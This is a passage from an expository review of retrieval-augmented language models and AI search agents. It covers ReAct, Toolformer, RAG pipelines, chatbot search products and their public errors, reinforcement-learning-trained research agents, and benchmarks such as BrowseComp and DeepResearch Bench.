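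WebGPT had learned to browse from thousands of demonstrations, but PaLM saw only six examples for HotpotQA, which Yao and colleagues wrote by hand. One of them asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into:

1. The first thought is a plan to find the area and then its elevation. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns a description of an episode of mountain building.
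2. The next thought notes that this text doesn't mention the eastern sector. Looking up "eastern sector" on the page returns a sentence saying that it extends into the High Plains.
3. The elevation of the High Plains is now the missing fact, but a search for "High Plains" finds that the name refers to two different regions.
4. A more specific search, for "High Plains (United States)", returns a passage saying that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
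5. The last thought identifies this as the answer, and the finish action returns it.

Search did not always help. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 27.4, below the 29.4 that PaLM scored with chain-of-thought prompting, reasoning step by step from its parameters alone. On FEVER, ReAct labeled 60.9 percent of claims correctly, against 56.3 percent for chain-of-thought prompting, though Yao and colleagues did not apply FEVER's requirement to return evidence.

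"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" also examines 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts each for ReAct and for prompting without search. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56 percent of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. But 23 percent of ReAct's failures came from unhelpful search results, and 47 percent from reasoning errors, such as repeating the same thought and action in a loop. Even among correct answers, 14 percent of those without search relied on something made up, compared with 6 percent for ReAct. Exact match doesn't measure this benefit because it scores only the final answer.

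The best results came from combining the methods. On HotpotQA, the system tried ReAct first and, if that gave no answer within seven steps, took the most common answer from 21 attempts without search. This raised the score to 35.1.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questioned why ReAct works. On planning tasks such as the text game AlfWorld, the gains came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the new task, not from alternating thoughts and actions. These tasks don't involve looking up facts, so the finding may not apply to question answering.

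Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues proposed in 2022, has a more rigid format. The model writes a follow-up question, a search engine or the model answers it, and this repeats until the model can answer the original question. Self-Ask scored a few percentage points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on three sets of multi-step questions, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024).

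Press and colleagues designed Self-Ask to address what they called the compositionality gap. A model may correctly answer who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. This gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found it in newer models too, so breaking up a question can help even when the model can already answer each part correctly.

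### Toolformer

Toolformer does change the model, but it needs only a handful of human-written examples for each tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. The tools included a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator and a question-answering system. They ran every call and kept it only if

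L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the model's loss on the words that follow, given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. One text mentions that *The New England Journal of Medicine* is a trademark of "the MMS". A call with the question of who publishes the journal returns "Massachusetts Medical Society", which makes "MMS" easier to predict. If the loss is 2.4 with no call, 2.3 with the call but no result, and 0.9 with the call and its result, the difference is 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0. At that threshold, the method kept 60,974 texts with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculations.

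Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the texts with the useful calls left in. On three parts of LAMA, the resulting model, Toolformer, beat the much larger GPT-3, and it beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5 to 19 points. It called the question-answering system, Atlas, for 98 percent of the statements, and much of its advantage came from Atlas's answers.

The filter tests whether a result helps predict the text, not whether it is true. If a web page contains a false claim, a search that returns the correct fact may make the page's next words harder to predict, and the filter will then discard the search.

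### Why developers stopped retraining the model

Many of the best models were available only through a commercial interface, so outside developers could send them text but not change their parameters or use their internal representations. Even an open model was expensive to train. Shi and colleagues noted that fine-tuning BLOOM took 72 graphics processors costing $15,000 each, just over $1 million in total. Ram and colleagues thought the need for retraining was a likely reason earlier retrieval methods had not spread.

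Instruction tuning also reduced the need for worked examples, such as the 15 that Lazaridou and colleagues used. Longer inputs made it practical to put many passages in one prompt, instead of running the model separately on each passage as REPLUG did.

Using an unmodified language model mainly meant giving up joint training with the retriever. A general-purpose retriever returns passages that resemble the question, which may not be the ones that help the model answer. In the original RAG model, joint training had added 3 to 6 points on Natural Questions. Training REPLUG's retriever added less than a point, but its language model stayed fixed.

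The model also no longer learned to read the passages its retriever found. Atlas scored 60.4 on Natural Questions after training on the full dataset, about 15 points more than Codex with REPLUG. Shi and colleagues attributed this gap to test questions that nearly repeat training questions. That probably explains part of it, but earlier experiments with Atlas had shown a large benefit from learning to read passages.

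Joining the passages in one prompt also removes the weights that RAG and REPLUG assigned to each passage, which were a rough clue to where an answer came from. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that even with the weights, it was unclear when the model relied on a passage and when it relied on its parameters.

### How RAG came to mean a simpler pipeline

In 2020, RAG was the name of a particular model with joint training. By the end of 2023, it usually meant a pipeline that finds the passages closest to the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt. The developer stores embeddings of all the passages, now usually called chunks, in a vector database, which is designed to find similar lists of numbers quickly. Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023) call this pipeline "naive RAG" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* and describe it as becoming prominent soon after ChatGPT.

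Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, still define RAG by the 2020 formula, which averages predictions over passages, but their algorithm joins the passages into one prompt and does no averaging. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, classify RAG among methods that improve a model's output without retraining it.

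This pipeline is easy to build, but splitting documents can separate a statement from its context. A chunk that reads "He served until 2002" is of little use if the governor's name appears only in the previous chunk. Gao and colleagues list several remedies, including overlapping the chunks, labeling them with details such as dates, rewriting queries and using a second model to rerank the results.

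### Long inputs and file search

By 2025, several commercial models accepted inputs of about a million tokens. A developer with a long contract or a few reports could put the whole text in the prompt instead of splitting it into chunks and storing them in a database. This avoids retrieval errors, although the model still has to find the relevant sentence. Large collections don't fit. DPR's copy of Wikipedia has 21 million passages of up to about 150 tokens each, or roughly 3 billion tokens, which is about 3,000 times the limit. Answering each question is also slower and more expensive with a full million-token prompt, which contains over 600 times as much text as ten such passages.

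Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code instead list a project's files, search them for exact words and open the parts that look relevant, much as ReAct searched for a page and then looked up a phrase on it. The agent reads the files as they are, so it has no index to rebuild after each edit. Exact matching suits program code because a function has the same name wherever it appears. It works less well for ordinary prose, where the agent may have to guess that a passage uses "buried" instead of "destroyed", and each extra search takes time.

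Neither approach had made the vector database obsolete by October 2026, when Sunil and colleagues still presented it as part of the standard RAG system. They also described newer systems that retrieve whole documents instead of chunks.

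## Search built into chat products

From the end of 2022, companies added web search to public chatbots. Users see little of how a question leads to an answer with links, but company documentation describes much of the process.

### From question to cited answer

The assistant first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude models search when a question depends on recent or changing information, such as news or prices, and answer directly when it concerns established facts, mathematics or programming. "Who is governor of Alaska?" would therefore probably lead to a search, while "Who was governor of Alaska in 2001?" might not. Because this rule depends on whether a fact may have changed, not on how well the model can recall it, it could work poorly for old but obscure facts, which models recall worst.

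Next, the model turns the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then search for one of the drugs by name with "CHS-114 conference 2025". It can also add details it has saved about the user. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

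Google sends several related queries at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google has not published how many queries a typical question produces. In *Initial Research*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put the average at 10.7 per prompt for Gemini 3 and found that people almost never typed 95 percent of these queries themselves.

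OpenAI's developer guide lists three actions for fetching text: searching, opening a page and finding text on a page. WebGPT had commands for all three. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write a short program that discards irrelevant results before they reach the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, the company supplies search results to both its Copilot assistant and ChatGPT. Its system uses embeddings for the first search and can return single passages instead of whole documents, with a record of each passage's source page.

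Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes four inputs the model uses to write an answer: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a "metaprompt" of standing instructions, including one to base the answer on the search results.

Finally, the system attaches links. Each of Claude's citations contains a page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. In Anthropic's example, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The cited Wikipedia extract gives his dates and professions but not his birthplace, so a reader has to open the page to check it.

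A link also doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the page. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that the company's models find more supporting pages while they generate a response, so some links may lead to pages that contributed nothing to the text. Citations can also leave out pages that the model consulted. OpenAI gives developers a list of all the consulted pages, which is often longer than the list of citations.

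The table separates what at least one company has disclosed from what outsiders mostly have to infer.

| Step | Disclosed | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | Kinds of question that call for a search | How developers train the model to decide |
| Writing queries | Examples of rewritten queries | How many queries Google sends |
| Fetching text | The available actions and the general method of retrieval | Why one page ranks above another for a given question |
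| Writing the answer | What goes into the prompt | Which statements come from the parameters |
| Attaching links | The format of a citation | Whether the system checks that the page supports the sentence |

### Bing Chat and Bard

The start-up Perplexity released an early chat product with built-in search in December 2022, with numbered citations in its answers. Microsoft followed on 7 February 2023 with a new version of its search engine Bing that included a chatbot. In its launch announcement, *Reinventing search*, Microsoft (2023) stated that Bing "cites all its sources" and described its OpenAI model as faster and more accurate than its predecessors.

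Gordon (2023) reports in *Fortune* that Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, found answers in the launch demonstration of Bing's chatbot that were incomplete, confusingly sourced or wrong. For example, Bing gave incorrect figures when summarising an earnings report by the clothing retailer Gap. It had apparently found the right document and made the mistake when writing the answer.

By April, Microsoft had acknowledged that Bing could add statements that were not in its search results. The company's early tests suggested that this happened more often with calculations, company earnings, precise dates and prices. Bing provided links, as Microsoft had promised, but the linked pages did not always support the answer.

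Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and Google promised that it would draw on the web for fresh, high-quality answers. In a promotional example, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken with the Very Large Telescope in Chile in 2004. The mistake cut Google's market value by billions of dollars, and employees complained that the company had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft.

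Google did not publish what text, if any, Bard had retrieved, so the cause of the error can only be inferred. NASA had announced in 2022 that Webb had taken its first image of a planet outside our solar system. Bard may have found that news and dropped the word "its", or it may have generated the claim from its parameters alone. Correct information was easy to find in either case, so the error probably arose when Bard wrote the answer. The example showed no source, and nobody at Google caught the error before publication.

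### ChatGPT's browsing tool

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers a browsing tool in May 2023 and suspended it on 3 July. Users had found that ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of a web page when asked, even if the page was behind a paywall. OpenAI brought browsing back in late September.

Bard had made a false statement, whereas this system copied its source too closely. An exact copy is ideal for checking a claim, but a reader who has one may not subscribe to the publication it came from. This conflict had not arisen with WebGPT because it was a research project with no customers.

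### AI Overviews and the glue on the pizza

On 14 May 2024, Google announced AI Overviews, summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. The slogan, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *Pizza Glue and Rock Eaters*, was "Let Google do the searching for you". Within weeks, people were sharing an overview that recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza and another that advised eating rocks.

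Google's post *AI Overviews* traced the search feature's advice to put glue on pizza to a discussion forum. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* adds that some of the strange answers came from jokes posted about ten years earlier. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The AI-generated answer linked to that page.

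Both failures came mainly from the choice of sources. Google said that it had built AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results, and that they generally did not hallucinate. Both statements are consistent with the glue recipe, which did appear on a web page. The answer could be traced to a source that supported it, but it was false, much like GopherCite's answer that Red Bull gives you wings. The model could also have caught the problem when it wrote the answer, since it had surely learned in training that people don't eat glue.

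Google's fixes were mostly to the earlier steps. It limited the use of satire and user-written content as sources, and got better at detecting nonsensical questions so that they would not trigger an overview. It also said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where current and factual information matters most.

It is hard to tell from Google's account how often AI Overviews were wrong. The company said they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the passages it had long displayed above search results, but gave no figure for either. It reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million queries that produced an overview, a figure that covers harmful or obscene content, not ordinary mistakes. Google also pointed out that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy.

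### ChatGPT search, Claude and AI Mode

OpenAI tested a search engine called SearchGPT with 10,000 users from July 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and moved its best features into ChatGPT on 31 October. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) describes the model as a version of GPT-4o trained partly on the outputs of o1-preview, a reasoning model. ChatGPT search used outside search engines, including Bing, and material that publishers supplied directly. At first only paying subscribers and people on the SearchGPT waiting list had access, but by February 2025 anyone could use it without an account.

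In its launch announcement for ChatGPT search, OpenAI promised "fast, timely answers with links to relevant web sources". The announcement emphasized saving effort more than accuracy, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the product a "way faster/easier way" to find information, according to Fortune (2024). On its help page, OpenAI now warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open a source to check that it supports the answer.

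Anthropic added web search to Claude on 20 March 2025, first for paying users in the United States and from 27 May for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) claimed only that search would improve accuracy on tasks that benefit from recent data. The company also promised "direct citations" so that users could easily check facts. The 150-character extracts in Claude's citations help with this, but they will often be too short to support a whole sentence. Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, was surprised that Anthropic gave no details of how the search worked. Anthropic later published many of these details in its developer documentation.

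Google opened AI Mode to users in the United States in May 2025, after about three months of testing, as Solis reports in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. Unlike AI Overviews, which add a summary to a page of results, AI Mode is a conversation in which users can ask follow-up questions. Google recommended it for comparisons and other questions that might previously have taken several searches. It ran on a version of Gemini 2.5.

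Google moved AI Mode to Gemini 4 in late 2026. From 13 October, paying subscribers could choose a version called Argon (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*). On 12 November, Google released another version, Hydrogen, to all users worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). Search Live, which answers spoken questions, had also switched to Gemini 4 by 2 December (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*). Subscribers got a third version, Neon, on 3 December (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*).

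Google called Gemini 4 Hydrogen the biggest model upgrade to Search yet, according to Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). It listed improvements mainly in understanding complicated questions, following instructions and presenting answers with images and tables. Google also said a better model would improve query fan-out and lead users to a wider range of websites. The basic design therefore stayed the same, but a stronger model wrote the queries and answers.

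### Speed, advertising and publishers

WebGPT's best version browsed the web 64 times for each question, which is hardly practical for a product that serves millions of people. Microsoft's engineers aim for searches of about 100 milliseconds, and report that 95 percent finish within 165 milliseconds. They have to balance speed, the quality of the results and the amount of text the model reads. They also point out that mistakes matter more than in ordinary search, because a model may base its answer on a bad result that a person could skip.

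Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the text the model reads. In the Shannon example, a single search brought the input to 6,039 tokens. Looking up one fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more, which costs at least 10 cents in search fees. Developers can save money by capping the number of searches, but the model might then miss a page that contradicts the ones it found.

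Sending the model short passages instead of whole pages saves time and money, but it removes the surrounding context. A forum comment about glue, for example, looks more like a real recipe without the jokes around it. Google has not disclosed how much of the page its model received, so it is unclear whether missing context contributed to the answer that recommended glue on pizza.

Bing's chatbot was free and carried ads from the start, according to VentureBeat's *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (2023). Google had brought ads to AI Overviews and AI Mode by September 2025, as Silverchair (2025) noted in a briefing on AI Mode. In November 2026, Search Engine Land headlines reported new "multiturn" ads in AI Mode and new bidding options for advertisers in ChatGPT.

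A company that earns money when users buy something has a reason to favour answers that lead to purchases, even if advertisers cannot change what an answer says. Users cannot easily tell whether the company does this, which is why Shah and Bender had asked developers to be open about such interests.

Commercial pressure can also favour accuracy, since one false sentence from Bard was extremely expensive for Google. But this pressure applies mainly to errors that people notice. The glue recipe was absurd enough to spread around the world, while a slightly wrong earnings figure would usually go unnoticed and cost the company nothing.

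Publishers influenced both the links that chat products displayed and the text that they searched. OpenAI consulted news organisations including the Associated Press, Reuters and *Le Monde* when it developed ChatGPT search. Microsoft later made Copilot's citations more prominent and said it had designed the change with publishers in mind, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft brings AI Search to Copilot with emphasis on citations*.

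Citations in chat products with built-in search help readers check claims and send visitors to publishers, but these purposes can conflict. Readers can check a claim most easily when the exact sentence that supports it appears beside the answer, as in GopherCite. However, a full quotation gives them less reason to visit the publisher's page. A prominent link with little or no quoted text suits publishers better, but readers must then search the page for the evidence.

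Publishers can also keep their pages out of AI search. A site appears in ChatGPT search only if it allows OpenAI's crawler, and Google now has a setting that controls whether a site can appear in its AI features. This gives publishers some control over their work, but the best source on a subject may then be missing from the corpus. If a newspaper opts out and a website that paraphrases its articles does not, an assistant may cite the paraphrase.

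## Deep research agents

A chat assistant usually needs one to three searches to look up a fact. A deep research agent works for minutes, often runs more than 20 searches, and returns a long report with citations. It uses what it reads to write the next query, often including a name from the last results. By contrast, QUALIFIER in 2002 retried a failed search by dropping words from the same query.

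The basic loop of thought, action and result is ReAct's. Deep research agents typically add a plan at the start and notes along the way, because dozens of web pages soon overflow the model's input. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes one way of keeping notes:

S_t, τ_{t+1}, a_{t+1} ~ π(· | q, S_{t−1}, a_t, o_t).

Here q is the question, S_{t−1} is the report so far, and a_t and o_t are the latest action and its result. The model π uses these to write an updated report S_t, its next thought τ_{t+1} and its next action a_{t+1}. It no longer has access to the earlier pages, so it loses anything it left out of the report unless it searches again. WebGPT had the same limitation with its saved quotations.

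### One question, step by step

In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed Alibaba's agent through a question about a musician. In a simplified version of the question, the musician won a certain award and comes from a country that joined the European Union in 1995. Their best-known work dates from the early 2010s, was inspired by childhood, was made in a small studio's backroom and belongs to a subgenre known for euphoric finales.

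1. The first searches established that the award was a Grammy.
2. By the eighth step, the agent had guessed that the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria and that the subgenre was progressive house. It searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric".
3. It later settled on Otto Knows, a Swedish producer who released "Million Voices" in 2012.
4. It then went through the clues one by one. Nothing it had read mentioned childhood, so it planned another search.

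The query in the second step could easily have gone wrong. A conventional retriever treated it as a search for video game studios, and a program that expands queries with likely details interpreted "Backroom Studio" as a company's name and placed it in Los Angeles. If an agent accepts such a result, its next queries will be about the wrong studio, and the pages they return will seem to confirm the mistake.

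If an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and never recovers from an error, it will succeed only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). Agents do recover, but they need extra searches to do so. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the retriever the agent's recent history, including the documents the agent had already found. Irrelevant documents then influenced later searches, and 11 percent of the runs never found a relevant document. Those runs averaged 37 searches, compared with 27 across all runs.

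Checking the clues at the end helps, but the check can contain errors. The agent's final answer was right, but its notes list Otto Knows as the winner of the 2017 Grammy for best dance recording, which actually went to the Chainsmokers.

### The products

Google launched Gemini Deep Research for paying subscribers on 11 December 2024. In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) explains that the model first drafts a research plan, which the user can revise or approve. It then spends a few minutes searching, reading and searching again before writing a report with links to its sources. Google advertised the tool mainly as a way to save hours of work.

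OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with deep research, a product that ran on a version of its o3 reasoning model and took 5 to 30 minutes per report. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company put more emphasis on reliability, promising "thorough, precise, and reliable research" and citations that would make every report easy to verify. It also admitted that the agent sometimes made up facts, could struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

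Both companies have kept upgrading their agents. In December 2025, Google moved its agent to Gemini 3 Pro and opened it to outside developers (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). In April 2026, it released two successors built with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can search private sources as well as the web, according to Haas and Tadepalli (2026) in *Deep Research Max*. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users restrict searches to sites they trust and interrupt the agent to redirect it. Restricting searches partly addresses the problem with rumours, though it leaves the choice of sources to the user.

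### Search-R1

OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks but has not published the details. Academic work gives a better idea of how such training can work. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained small open models to search while reasoning. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software pauses it, runs the search, pastes in the top three passages and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

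Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL[π_θ(y | x; R) ‖ π_ref(y | x; R)],

where x is the question, R is the search engine and y is the whole transcript, including the retrieved passages. The reward r is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises the model π_θ for moving too far from π_ref, a reference copy of the model, much like the penalty used for WebGPT. Nobody demonstrates good searches or labels good queries, so the model has to learn how to search from the reward.

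The retrieved passages need special treatment, because the model did not write them. If training raised the probability of every token in a successful transcript, it would also be teaching the model to produce Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore set I_t to 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved tokens, and averaged over only the first kind:

J = Σ_t I_t g_t / Σ_t I_t,

where g_t is token t's contribution to the training objective. In a transcript with 200 tokens of the model's own and 800 tokens of passages, four fifths of the terms would otherwise concern other people's text. The retrieved text still affects what the model writes next, but training does not reward the model for predicting it.

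This masking raised average exact match over seven datasets from 34.3 to 43.1. *SSRL* (2025) found that masking also helped when the model generated the "retrieved" text itself, so the benefit can't be due simply to the passages coming from outside the model.

The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. MuSiQue questions require several steps.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven datasets |
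|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no further training | 13.4 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| One search, no further training | 34.9 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

Search-R1's average score was about 40 percent higher than that of the ordinary one-search pipeline. The model also learned to search more often as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching. But the one-search system had no training on these questions, so the comparison mixes the benefits of repeated searching and training. Earlier experiments with Atlas had shown how much a model gains just from learning to read retrieved passages. A one-search system trained with the same rewards would have been a fairer baseline.

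### Training on the live web

Search-R1 was trained to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argued that this setting is unrealistically clean, since real searches return irrelevant pages and some sites block automated readers. They trained a model of the same size on live web searches, with up to ten tool calls per question. A second model read each web page in segments, extracted relevant information and stopped if the first segments looked irrelevant.

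Each training step involved 4,096 attempts at answering questions, so the team spread the tool calls over 50 servers and reused the results of repeated queries. They also removed every question that the model could answer without searching in any of ten tries. Otherwise, the model might have earned its rewards from parametric knowledge and learned little about search.

DeepResearcher's reward was the word overlap (F1) between the model's answer and the reference answer, or −1 if the output had the wrong format. As in Search-R1, the training loss excluded the retrieved text. DeepResearcher beat Search-R1 on all seven test sets when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills.

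The claim about DeepResearcher seems too strong. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two datasets Search-R1 had trained on, DeepResearcher led by less than 2 points. Its lead was much larger on TriviaQA (85.0 to 76.2) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (66.6 to 47.9), but only DeepResearcher had trained on those. The best evidence for the claim comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that neither system had trained on and that Wikipedia does not fully cover. DeepResearcher scored 72.8 and Search-R1 scored 57.6. But Search-R1 could search only Wikipedia, even during the test. R1-Searcher, another trained agent, had web access during the test and scored 65.6, so access to more pages may account for about half the gap.

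Alibaba's team tested its methods for Tongyi DeepResearch on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which is cheap and gives the same results every time, then did the final training with real web tools. The model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion for each token. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on a large amount of machine-written agent behaviour, then on successful transcripts from other open models.

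Its reward was again 1 or 0 for a correct or incorrect answer. In simplified form, training compares each attempt i with the other attempts at the same question:

A_i = R_i − mean(R).

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25. The right attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the model always or never gets a question right, every advantage is zero, so the team kept replacing such questions with ones of medium difficulty. They concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

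### BrowseComp

These agents need harder tests than Natural Questions. OpenAI's BrowseComp has more than 1,000 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question about Otto Knows, for example, describes him only through indirect clues, and thousands of musicians fit any one of them, so no single search is likely to find him. But anyone who has his name can check the clues in a few minutes, and a grader only has to compare the name with the reference answer.

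Scores rose quickly. The 2025 figures come from *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* and Google's announcement, and the last comes from SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

| System | Date reported | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 30.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 2025 | 43.4 |
| OpenAI deep research | 2025 | 51.5 |
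| Tongyi DeepResearch, several agents in parallel | 2025 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | December 2025 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 85.9 |

The last score dates from April 2026, so it may well have been beaten since. Small open models have improved too. *SearchSwarm* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to hand parts of a task to other agents, and the model scored 66.5 on a subset of 200 questions. That is higher than any 2025 score in the table, though the subset may be easier or harder than the full test.

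Tests for search agents are unusual in that the agent may find the answer key. OpenAI found that answers to GAIA, another public benchmark, had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites before running its own test. BrowseComp also covers only part of what these products do. Few users want a single obscure name, and an agent's ability to find one is little evidence that it can write a complete, properly sourced 20-page report.

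### Giving the retriever the agent's reasoning

An agent's success also depends on its retriever, which normally receives only the query. In one example, an agent searched for "Backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", a poor query by itself, just after writing that it was looking for a Grammy-winning composer, probably of progressive house. AgentIR embeds this reasoning together with the query. Since the agent writes the reasoning anyway, the retriever does not need another model to interpret the query.

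Training such a retriever requires examples of queries from the middle of a search, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Chen and colleagues created these examples by running an agent on questions whose answers and useful documents they already knew. At each step, they took the top 50 results, added the useful documents, and gave a language model the correct answer and had it rank them all. They used the top document as the right example and the bottom seven as wrong ones. They then trained the retriever on 5,238 such cases with a contrastive loss, much as DPR's developers had.

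They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed document collection so that researchers can compare retrievers fairly. All the reported results use Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent.

| Retriever | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% | 32.9 |
| Dense retriever with 4 billion parameters | 48.7% | 31.0 |
| The same, given the reasoning | 55.5% | 29.2 |
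| The same, trained on the new examples | 59.4% | 28.0 |
| AgentIR (both changes) | 66.3% | 25.9 |

Changing only the retriever nearly doubled the agent's score compared with BM25, so scores on such tests depend on the retriever as well as the language model. The gains were similar with two other agents, but for one of them, adding the reasoning without training the retriever raised the score only from 50.5 to 50.9 percent.

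Giving the retriever all of the agent's reasoning worked no better than giving it only the latest. The latest reasoning tends to repeat what the agent has confirmed and leave out abandoned guesses. In the music example, an early guess was the composer Jesper Kyd, and a retriever that still had his name in its input might have kept returning pages about him.

### Grading whole reports

A report has no single right answer to compare it with. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had experts write 100 research tasks in 22 fields and scored the reports in two ways. For quality, a language model compares each report with a reference report on criteria written for that task:

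score = S_report / (S_report + S_reference),

so a report as good as the reference gets 50 percent. For citations, a language model extracts each claim and its link, and another step fetches the page and judges whether it supports the claim.

| System | Report quality | Citations that support the claim | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
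| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

The two agents with the best reports had the least accurate citations. Gemini's figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations in an average report, compared with three or four for Perplexity. This is partly because Gemini cited so much more, and a reader might reasonably prefer 111 good citations and 25 bad ones to 31 good and three bad. But the quality score could not have penalised bad citations, because Du and colleagues removed the citation formatting before judging quality. Gemini's first place also calls for some caution because Gemini wrote the reference reports and a Gemini model was the judge, although the scores tracked those of human experts.

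*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that grading only the final report misses how well the agent searched and reasoned. It keeps the same tasks and adds checklists of what each report should contain.

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the machine-written references with 100 Wikipedia "Good Articles", which have passed review by human editors. All were new in 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The writing score reflects how often a judge model preferred the agent's article to Wikipedia's on 39 criteria. Coverage is the share of Wikipedia's facts that the agent's article also contains, and reference accuracy is the share of the agent's statements that the cited pages support.

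| System | Writing | Coverage | Reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3 | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| LangChain's open framework with GPT-5 | 53.6 | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2 | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 31.1 | 25.1% | 57.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4 | 29.2% | 28.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 15.1 | 22.7% | – |
| DeepResearcher | 2.3 | 5.6% | – |

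The judge preferred Gemini 3 Pro's prose to Wikipedia's more often than not, but Gemini's articles contained less than a third of the facts in Wikipedia's. For an article on parasitic ants, the agents found the general definitions but missed details such as gene counts. A good article may not need some of the missing facts, so 100 percent is not a realistic target.

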